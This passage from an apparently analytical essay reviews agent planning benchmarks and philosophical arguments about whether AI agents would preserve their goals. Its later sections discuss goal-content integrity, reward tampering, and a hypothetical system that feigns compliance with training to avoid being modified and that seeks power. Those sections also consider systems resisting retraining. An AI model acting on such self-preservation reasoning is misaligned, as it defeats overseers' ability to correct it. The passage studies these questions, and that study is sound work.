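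Mehta and Datta also measured how much the plan affected the model's internal state just before each action. They replayed the same run with and without the exchange in which the agent had stated its plan, and calculated

contrast = 1 − cos(h₁, h₂)

where h₁ and h₂ are the lists of numbers that represent the model's state in the two versions. The contrast is zero when the lists point in the same direction. It averaged 0.453 at the first action after the plan and 0.110 at the second.

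This result doesn't show that the model forgets its plan after one step, because the first action and the reasoning written alongside it already reflected the plan, and both versions included them from then on. The model could therefore depend less on the plan itself, as a cook who has started chopping the nuts depends less on the recipe. In a smaller test with another model, Qwen3-32B, the contrast grew over time.

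Reminders seem to help more when the agent still has its history. Liu and colleagues studied 21,120 runs in which four models tried to fix software bugs. The standard plan told the agent to find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, fix the code and check the result. All four models fixed fewer bugs without the plan and more bugs when the harness repeated it every five steps.

To measure how closely an agent followed its plan, Liu and colleagues combined the share of planned phases it carried out, the share it carried out in the right order, and a penalty for adding other phases:

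compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

An agent that found the code, changed it and stopped would cover half the phases, have half in the right order and add nothing. Its compliance would be the geometric mean of the three scores, (0.5 × 0.5 × 1)^(1/3), or about 0.63.

Agents did worse with an incomplete plan than with no plan. This was partly a technical problem, because DeepSeek-R1 often wrote its commands in the wrong format when the plan omitted a step. But two other models reproduced the bug less consistently when the plan left out only the reproduction step than when they had no plan. A person with a partial plan expects to fill in the gaps, but these models seem to have acted as if the missing step had been left out on purpose.

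Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, argue that many failures begin earlier, with a bad first commitment. They treat step-by-step reasoning as a rule for choosing whichever action has the highest immediate score:

π(s) = argmaxₐ r(s, a)

Here s is the agent's current situation and r(s, a) is the score for taking action a in that situation. Suppose one corridor scores 3 and leads nowhere, while another scores 2 and leads to a room worth 10. An agent following the rule picks the first corridor and ends with 3 points instead of 12. Wang and colleagues prove that this loss can be arbitrarily large. Keeping several routes open doesn't prevent the loss if the agent ranks them only by their scores so far.

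The researchers tested the idea by having a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, answer questions by following links between facts. When the model chose steps by their immediate scores, it often started with a wrong step that scored well, and it rarely recovered. When they forced a correct first step, it did about as well as a version that looked ahead.

The proof applies to language models only if their reasoning works like this rule. A model that writes out where each corridor leads before choosing is looking ahead, even though it does so in words. The rule also works well if the scores already reflect long-term value.

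Wang and colleagues' method, FLARE, simulates where each action leads, uses the results to choose the next action, and then simulates again. The small model using FLARE often outperformed GPT-4o reasoning step by step. FLARE avoids bad commitments by committing to only one action at a time, which is nearly the opposite of Bratman's solution. This suits an environment where the agent can work out the result of every action in advance. Long simulations would make it slow, and other agents couldn't rely on a plan that might change at every step.

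### When the moment comes to act

An agent often has to meet a schedule condition while it is busy with something else. Liu and Gabriel (2026), in *PM-Bench*, tested this with a simulated week of 80 steps and 81 deferred tasks, such as taking asthma medication at 21:00 or booking an appointment when a slot opens. At each step, the agent chose an everyday activity and decided whether any task was due. Some cues appeared only if it checked the clock, its messages or another source. The score was

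2 × correct / (2 × correct + wrong + missed)

An agent that did 60 of the tasks on time, missed 21 and took 20 wrong actions would score 120 / 161, or about 75%. This scoring method penalizes both an agent that tries everything at every step and one that rarely acts.

Liu and Gabriel compared several aids across eight models. The reminders in this table prompted the agent to consider checking for cues:

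| Aid | Average score | Wrong actions, all models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.0% | 199 |
| A running to-do list | 62.8% | 134 |
| Reminders the agent could switch on | 65.1% | 178 |
| Automatic reminders every 30 minutes | 57.8% | 489 |

GPT-5.4 scored highest, at 79.1%, when it controlled its own reminders. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 78.9% with no aid. Agents struggled most with tasks where they had to look for a cue other than the time, and no set-up averaged more than 17% on these. An agent can read what it has to do from a to-do list, but it still has to recognize when to check whether the time has come to do it.

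Other tasks have no particular moment but require the agent to continue until it has done enough. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Push Your Agent*, introduced PushBench, which asks agents to find between 10 and 100 distinct items in collections of software files. A separate program checks each item, so an agent can't succeed just by announcing that it has finished. With GPT-5.4 and two simple agent programs, the success rates over 36 tasks were:

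| What the harness did | Native program | LangGraph program |
|---|---|---|
| Only carried out the agent's actions | 30.6% | 16.7% |
| Also refused to let it stop early | 47.2% | 22.2% |
| Also tracked its searches and submissions | 69.4% | 77.8% |

Without help from the harness, about two-thirds of the LangGraph program's submissions were duplicates, which tracking eliminated. Commercial coding agents also had trouble with large targets. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex CLI with GPT-5.4 completed many of the 50-item tasks but only three of nine 100-item tasks in each condition, and a checklist in the instructions didn't help. Nine tasks is a small sample, but items 51 to 100 were no harder to recognize than the first 50.

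In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) tested whether agents could wait for a larger reward. They adapted the marshmallow test, in which a child can have one marshmallow now or two later. At each of 20 steps, the agent could take one point and end the run or keep waiting for two. In 84,540 runs with eight older or smaller models, about 82% waited to the end. A constant 1% chance of giving in at each step would produce the same total, since 0.99²⁰ is about 0.82. But the actual risk varied between steps, and agents gave in at the first step in about 6% of runs.

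An agent that takes the point immediately may never have had a plan to abandon. Giving in at step 17 is stranger, since the agent loses a point to avoid three more steps of waiting that carried no penalty. When models gave in late, about a fifth of their explanations mentioned boredom or exhaustion. Bogdanov and colleagues think the models were probably reproducing how people explain giving in.

Agents that had to question themselves before acting were slightly more likely to give in, which fits Holton's advice not to reconsider a resolution. Assigned roles had a much larger effect. At any given step, the odds of giving in were nearly nine times as high for an agent playing a child as for one playing an adult. Some of the agents playing children may have been playing their part well rather than failing to wait.

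### A lapse of memory or of planning?

One way to separate the two is to give an agent the information it has lost and see whether the agent acts on it. By this test, many failures in PushBench were memory lapses. Success rose to 72% when Cai and colleagues added general-purpose memory systems to agents run by GPT-5.4, though these systems also differed from the simple programs in other ways. But preventing agents from stopping also helped, so some had given up while they still had time to continue.

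*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) provides a clearer case of something other than forgetting. Twelve models each ran a simulated startup for a year, starting with $200,000. The harness kept only the last 20 turns but showed the agent its own notes on every turn. About a third of the clients secretly added so much work that their deadlines became almost impossible to meet, and the agent had to learn which ones to avoid. Claude Opus 4.6 finished with an average of $1.27 million, while seven models ended with less than $200,000. The use of notes was the best predictor of success.

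Keeping notes didn't guarantee that an agent would follow its plan, though. On turn 7 of one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote down a correct formula for checking whether its staff could finish a job on time, and a rule to take one job at a time. On turn 8, with both rules still in its context, it accepted four jobs without inspecting any of them.

Sonnet had a partial excuse, because its second rule conflicted with the operator's instruction that every agent run several tasks at once when possible. But nothing in the instructions conflicted with checking whether a job was feasible. Grok 4.20 did something similar when it recorded that money was running out and then took a job from a client for whom it had never completed one successfully.

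These look like cases of akrasia, but the notes alone can't show whether the model still judged the rule to be right when it broke it, as akrasia requires. Bratman's account offers a safer description. On that account, an intention controls conduct and rules out incompatible options. Sonnet's notes did neither on turn 8, so they weren't working as a plan even though they described one correctly.

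More memory also isn't always better. He and colleagues let four of the models keep between 20 and 50 turns of history. Three did best with 30 turns and GPT-5.4 with 20, and all four did worse when they kept more. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) found that a coding agent often fell into idle loops after a few hours, even when its record was summarized. Restarting it every hour helped, as long as it first saved what it needed in files. Deleting history was very damaging in Mehta and Datta's test, but the agent there had no such files.

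Other long simulations are harder to interpret. In *CEO-Bench* (2026), most leading models struggled to run a startup for 500 simulated days without going bankrupt. But a manager who follows every plan can still bankrupt a company by forecasting badly.

Harnesses now often supply the persistence that agents lack. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), which tests whether persistent agents break rules, uses a harness that tells the agent to finish the task and sends it back to work up to six times if it stops early. The benchmark labels each message as automatic so that the agent doesn't mistake it for the user's permission. People use similar supports, such as a friend who takes someone home after one drink. But the friend can tell when the plan no longer makes sense, whereas a program that restarts an agent whenever it stops will do so even when the agent had a good reason to stop.

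### When departing from the plan was better

Agents do worse on several of these tests if they keep a plan too long. In PM-Bench, the user sometimes cancelled or rescheduled a task, and even the best set-up averaged 47% on tasks affected by such changes. In one YC-Bench run, Grok left a job neither finished nor cancelled for 81 days, until the company went bankrupt.

The bug-fixing experiments show that a generally useful plan can be wrong for a particular task. Without the standard plan, the four models together solved 96 problems that they had failed with it. Much of this was luck, because the same agent can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. After repeating the runs, Liu and colleagues found 31 problems where the difference was consistent. Agents following the plan had written faulty tests for reproducing the bug and then kept changing their code to satisfy them, while agents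 without it skipped the test and wrote a correct fix.

In the successful runs the agents had no plan to abandon, so their success doesn't show that they were good at deciding when to abandon one. The models may also have seen some of the fixes during training, in which case skipping the test worked only because they could reproduce those fixes. A better response to a faulty test would have been to notice the fault, drop the test and check the fix another way.

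GPT-5 mini came closer to that kind of judgement. Given the standard plan, it often skipped the test on easier bugs, where the report usually contained enough information to find the fault, and followed the plan more closely on harder ones. A programmer short on time who wanted working code might well do the same, even though it would lower her compliance score.

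## Must a rational artificial agent preserve its goals?

The agents that drifted in the investment simulations didn't choose to change their goals. Some theorists expect that an agent able to rewrite its own goals would choose not to. Suppose an agent wants there to be as many paperclips as possible and could make itself want cakes instead. If it did, its future self would bake cakes and the world would end up with fewer paperclips, which is a bad result by the agent's current goal.

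This reasoning goes back to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. In a lecture on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gives the example of an agent that loves books until a malicious arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. An agent that foresaw this would protect its utility function, which it uses to score outcomes, because it does best by its own standards if it continues "to maximize your utility, not some other utility".

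Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, uses *goal-content integrity* for an agent's tendency to preserve its final goals, the ones it has for their own sake. An agent is more likely to pursue its present final goals in the future if it still has them, so it has a reason now to prevent changes to them. But Bostrom expects intelligent agents to change their subgoals all the time. The translator could therefore drop her afterword, or even the novel, and keep everything she cares about for its own sake.

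Omohundro and Bostrom both allow exceptions. An agent might delete part of its utility function if storing that part took more resources than it was likely to be worth. It might have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. Or it might gain from letting others see that its goals had changed. Gauthier's farmer, who can't sincerely promise to return his neighbour's help, could solve his problem by making himself want to keep his commitments, provided the neighbour could verify the change. Bostrom adds that people sometimes change their goals willingly, as when someone decides to have a child, expecting to value that child in a way they don't yet.

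### The timing problem

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that dropping a goal is not instrumentally irrational. They distinguish *means-rationality*, which is adopting suitable means to one's ends, from *ends-rationality*, which is choosing one's ends for reasons. Omohundro and Bostrom can rely only on means-rationality, because they want their prediction to hold for agents with almost any ends, however pointless.

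In one of the paper's examples, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone presents her with it. On Monday night she decides to give up this goal, and on Tuesday she turns down a friend's cake. The argument has four steps:

1. Means-rationality requires an agent to take the necessary means to the goals it has, and only to those.
2. On Monday night Ronya still has her goal, but nobody is offering her cake, so she isn't failing to do anything the goal requires.
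3. On Tuesday she refuses the cake, but she no longer has the goal, so means-rationality doesn't require her to eat it.
4. There is therefore no time at which she fails to take a required means to a goal she has.

Southan and colleagues accept that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, so an agent can have a good instrumental reason to keep one. They deny only that dropping a goal would be irrational. They also don't predict that AI systems will drop their goals.

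Broome's bank robber can likewise stay coherent by giving up the robbery. Like defenders of time-slice rationality, Southan and colleagues judge Ronya each day only by the goals she has that day.

Their distinction also suggests why Omohundro's book-lover example is so persuasive. Most people think burning books is bad, which gives them a reason not to become arsonists. But that reason concerns which ends are worth having, and Omohundro's claim is supposed to apply even to an agent with no moral beliefs.

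### Choosing to change

One natural reply is that Ronya makes her decision on Monday, while she still has the goal. Suppose a robot wants a wall to be blue. Painting it takes two days, and the robot will lose this goal overnight unless it presses a button marked "keep goal". It paints all day without pressing the button, and the next morning it leaves the wall half painted. According to this reply, the robot made its mistake on the first day, because it wanted a blue wall, knew it would get one only by pressing the button, and didn't press it.

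Southan and colleagues call this the delay objection. They accept that an agent normally violates means-rationality if it ensures now that it will later lack the means to its goal, as the robot would if it poured away tomorrow's paint. But they make an exception when the means it gives up is the goal itself. A robot without paint would fail tomorrow at a goal it still had, whereas a robot that no longer had the goal would never fail at anything that was its goal at the time.

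This answer seems to misidentify what makes an agent means-irrational, which is failing to take the necessary means to its ends, whether or not it still has those ends when the results arrive. Suppose a mother wants her children to have enough money after she dies, when she will have no goals at all. If she knowingly lets her life insurance lapse for no reason, she acts against an end she has today. Southan and colleagues could reply that their exception doesn't cover insurance because insurance isn't a goal, but their reason for the exception still applies to her, because she will never fail at a goal she has at the time.

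Southan and colleagues' view is more plausible for goals that matter to an agent only while it has them. On Monday, Ronya may want to eat Tuesday's cake only if she still wants it on Tuesday. If she gives up that goal, she loses nothing she cares about on Monday. But the mother wants her children to have the money whether or not she is there to want it, and the robot may want a blue wall whether or not it goes on wanting one. Southan and colleagues are right that merely having a goal doesn't commit an agent to keeping it. But if an agent wants the world to turn out a certain way and knowingly prevents this by changing its goal, while gaining nothing else it wants, it is much harder to accept that the agent has made no mistake about means.

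### How the agent scores the future

Whether an agent would actually keep its goal depends on how it evaluates its options. Suppose a robot makes 10 paperclips a day and will run for ten days. It will make 10 paperclips today whatever it decides, but it can give itself a new goal, starting tomorrow, of baking cakes. It would then bake 20 cakes a day. If each paperclip or cake counts for one point, the robot's decision depends on what it counts:

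| What the robot counts | Score if it keeps its goal | Score if it switches | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's paperclips only | 10 | 10 | Either |
| All paperclips, predicting what its later self will do | 100 | 10 | Keeps its goal |
| All paperclips, assuming its later self will make them regardless | 100 | 100 | Either |
| Each day's output, judged by that day's goal | 100 | 190 | Switches |

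Omohundro and Bostrom have in mind a robot that counts all paperclips and predicts what its later self will do. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reaches a similar conclusion about agents that evaluate the future by their current reward function and consider how later changes to it would affect their behaviour. Under certain assumptions, the only instrumental goal such an agent can have for its reward function is to preserve it. In one example, the agent's best policy is to gather rocks and avoid both its user and the parameters of its reward function.

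A designer could remove an agent's incentive to preserve its goal by making it plan as if its later self would always share its current goal. Having the agent judge each day's output by that day's goal would be worse, because it would then want to give itself whatever goal was easiest to satisfy.

On Southan and colleagues' view, even the robot that scores keeping its goal at 100 and switching at 10 could switch without being means-irrational. But it would be choosing the option that scores lower on its only measure, so its designer would probably suspect a bug.

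Real agents may also have more than one goal. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that even if self-preservation helps an agent achieve one of its goals, it may not help with the whole set. Likewise, keeping a goal may help the agent achieve that goal but not the whole set. If the robot cares more about doing what its owner asks than about paperclips, and the owner asks it to switch to cakes, then switching is better by the robot's own standards.

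### Desires picked at random

If nobody knows what an agent wants, it may still be possible to estimate how likely it is to keep its desires. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, which always chooses the option with the highest expected utility, and picks its desires at random. Each way the world could turn out gets a random score, under three assumptions:

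- no outcome has a higher expected score than any other
- a score is as likely to be a given amount above the average as below it
- the score of one outcome gives no information about the score of another

Sia first decides whether to keep or change its desires, and then chooses between two prizes, *a* and *b*. If it changes its desires, it will choose *a*. Suppose it cares only about which prize it gets. Half the time it prefers *b*, so it keeps its desires in order to get *b*. Otherwise it prefers *a*, which it will get either way. It therefore sometimes has a reason to keep its desires but never a reason to change them.

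Sia might also care which desires it has. It can then expect to reach one of three outcomes: *a* with its old desires, *b* with its old desires, or *a* with its new ones. Gallow shows that Sia is still more than 50% likely to keep its desires. If the scores Sia gives the three outcomes come from the same distribution, each outcome is equally likely to be the best, so the chance that Sia keeps its desires is two in three. With ten prizes instead of two, it would be ten in eleven.

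This bias arises because Sia has more options if it keeps its desires. It can still get either prize, whereas its changed self would always take *a*. The calculation also assumes that Sia is a sophisticated chooser. A resolute agent, which can stick to its plans, has less need to protect its goals. If Sia were resolute, it could decide now to take *b* and do so even after its desires changed. It could then reach all four combinations of prize and desires, and it would be just as likely to change its desires as to keep them.

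Gallow doesn't assign probabilities to the decisions Sia might face, so the result doesn't show how often a real agent would be in a situation like this one. In some situations, changing goals is clearly better. Suppose Sia wants only to press a left-hand button as often as possible. Pressing it makes Sia want only to press the right-hand button, and pressing the right button makes it want to press the left again. Sia can keep its original goal only by never pressing the left button. If it has time for ten presses and lets its goal change, it will press the left button five times.

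Protecting a goal can also take too many resources. Gallow observes that being a billionaire would help with many ends, but that someone may reasonably not try to become one because of the time it would take. Likewise, Sia might let its desires change if guarding them would take most of its resources.

Gallow's result doesn't refute Southan and colleagues, because Gallow assumes that a rational agent uses its present desires to decide whether to keep them. The result shows how often such an agent would keep its desires in certain decisions, but not that every rational agent must decide this way.

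### What to expect of trained agents

Developers train an AI system for particular tasks rather than picking its goals at random, and Gallow concedes that the system may then be more likely to want to do those tasks than something arbitrary. Training also doesn't guarantee an ideally rational agent.

Those who expect trained systems to preserve their goals expect it only under certain conditions. *Institutional AI* (2026) considers systems that learn an objective that may differ from the one their developers trained them on. If that objective concerns what happens after the system's next update, the system might have an incentive to behave in the ways its training rewards, so that its developers don't modify it, and to seek power for the same reason. It would need to understand its training well enough to do this. A system that cared only about its current task would have no such incentive,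 just as the robot that counts only today's paperclips has no reason to protect its goal.

Omohundro expects that pressure will make irrational systems more rational. Others can exploit an agent whose preferences form a loop, so a self-improving system would have an incentive to find and remove such weaknesses in itself. But an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid exploitation without maximizing expected utility, as the owner of the Fabergé egg did by remembering what it had turned down. Bostrom notes that an agent that doesn't expect to meet clever bookmakers loses little by leaving some of its beliefs incoherent.

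Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is also sceptical that optimization will turn agents into expected utility maximizers, though he sees some truth in the idea that most goals favour the same means. He proves that no such shared means can rank all the options an agent might face. In many situations, then, a developer would have to know a system's goals to predict what it would do.

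If Southan and colleagues are right, means-rationality alone gives us no grounds for expecting a system to keep its goal. But they don't predict that the system will change its goal. It might be unable to, or training might have made it care about keeping the goal for its own sake.

Observing trained systems can therefore test predictions about their behaviour, but it can't settle whether dropping a goal is irrational. A system that resisted retraining to protect its goal would probably be judging the future by that goal, but this wouldn't show that accepting the retraining would have been irrational. A system that accepted retraining might have made a mistake, but it might also have only short-term goals or want to do what its developers ask. Goal drift in language-model agents is weak evidence about either question, since those agents don't seem to have chosen a new goal.

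Bostrom's prediction could also be true if Southan and colleagues were right about rationality. He chose to write about intelligence, meaning skill at prediction, planning and means-end reasoning, because he wants to know what systems will do. A system that scores every option by how many paperclips will result, and correctly predicts its own later behaviour, will normally keep its goal whether or not dropping it would be irrational.
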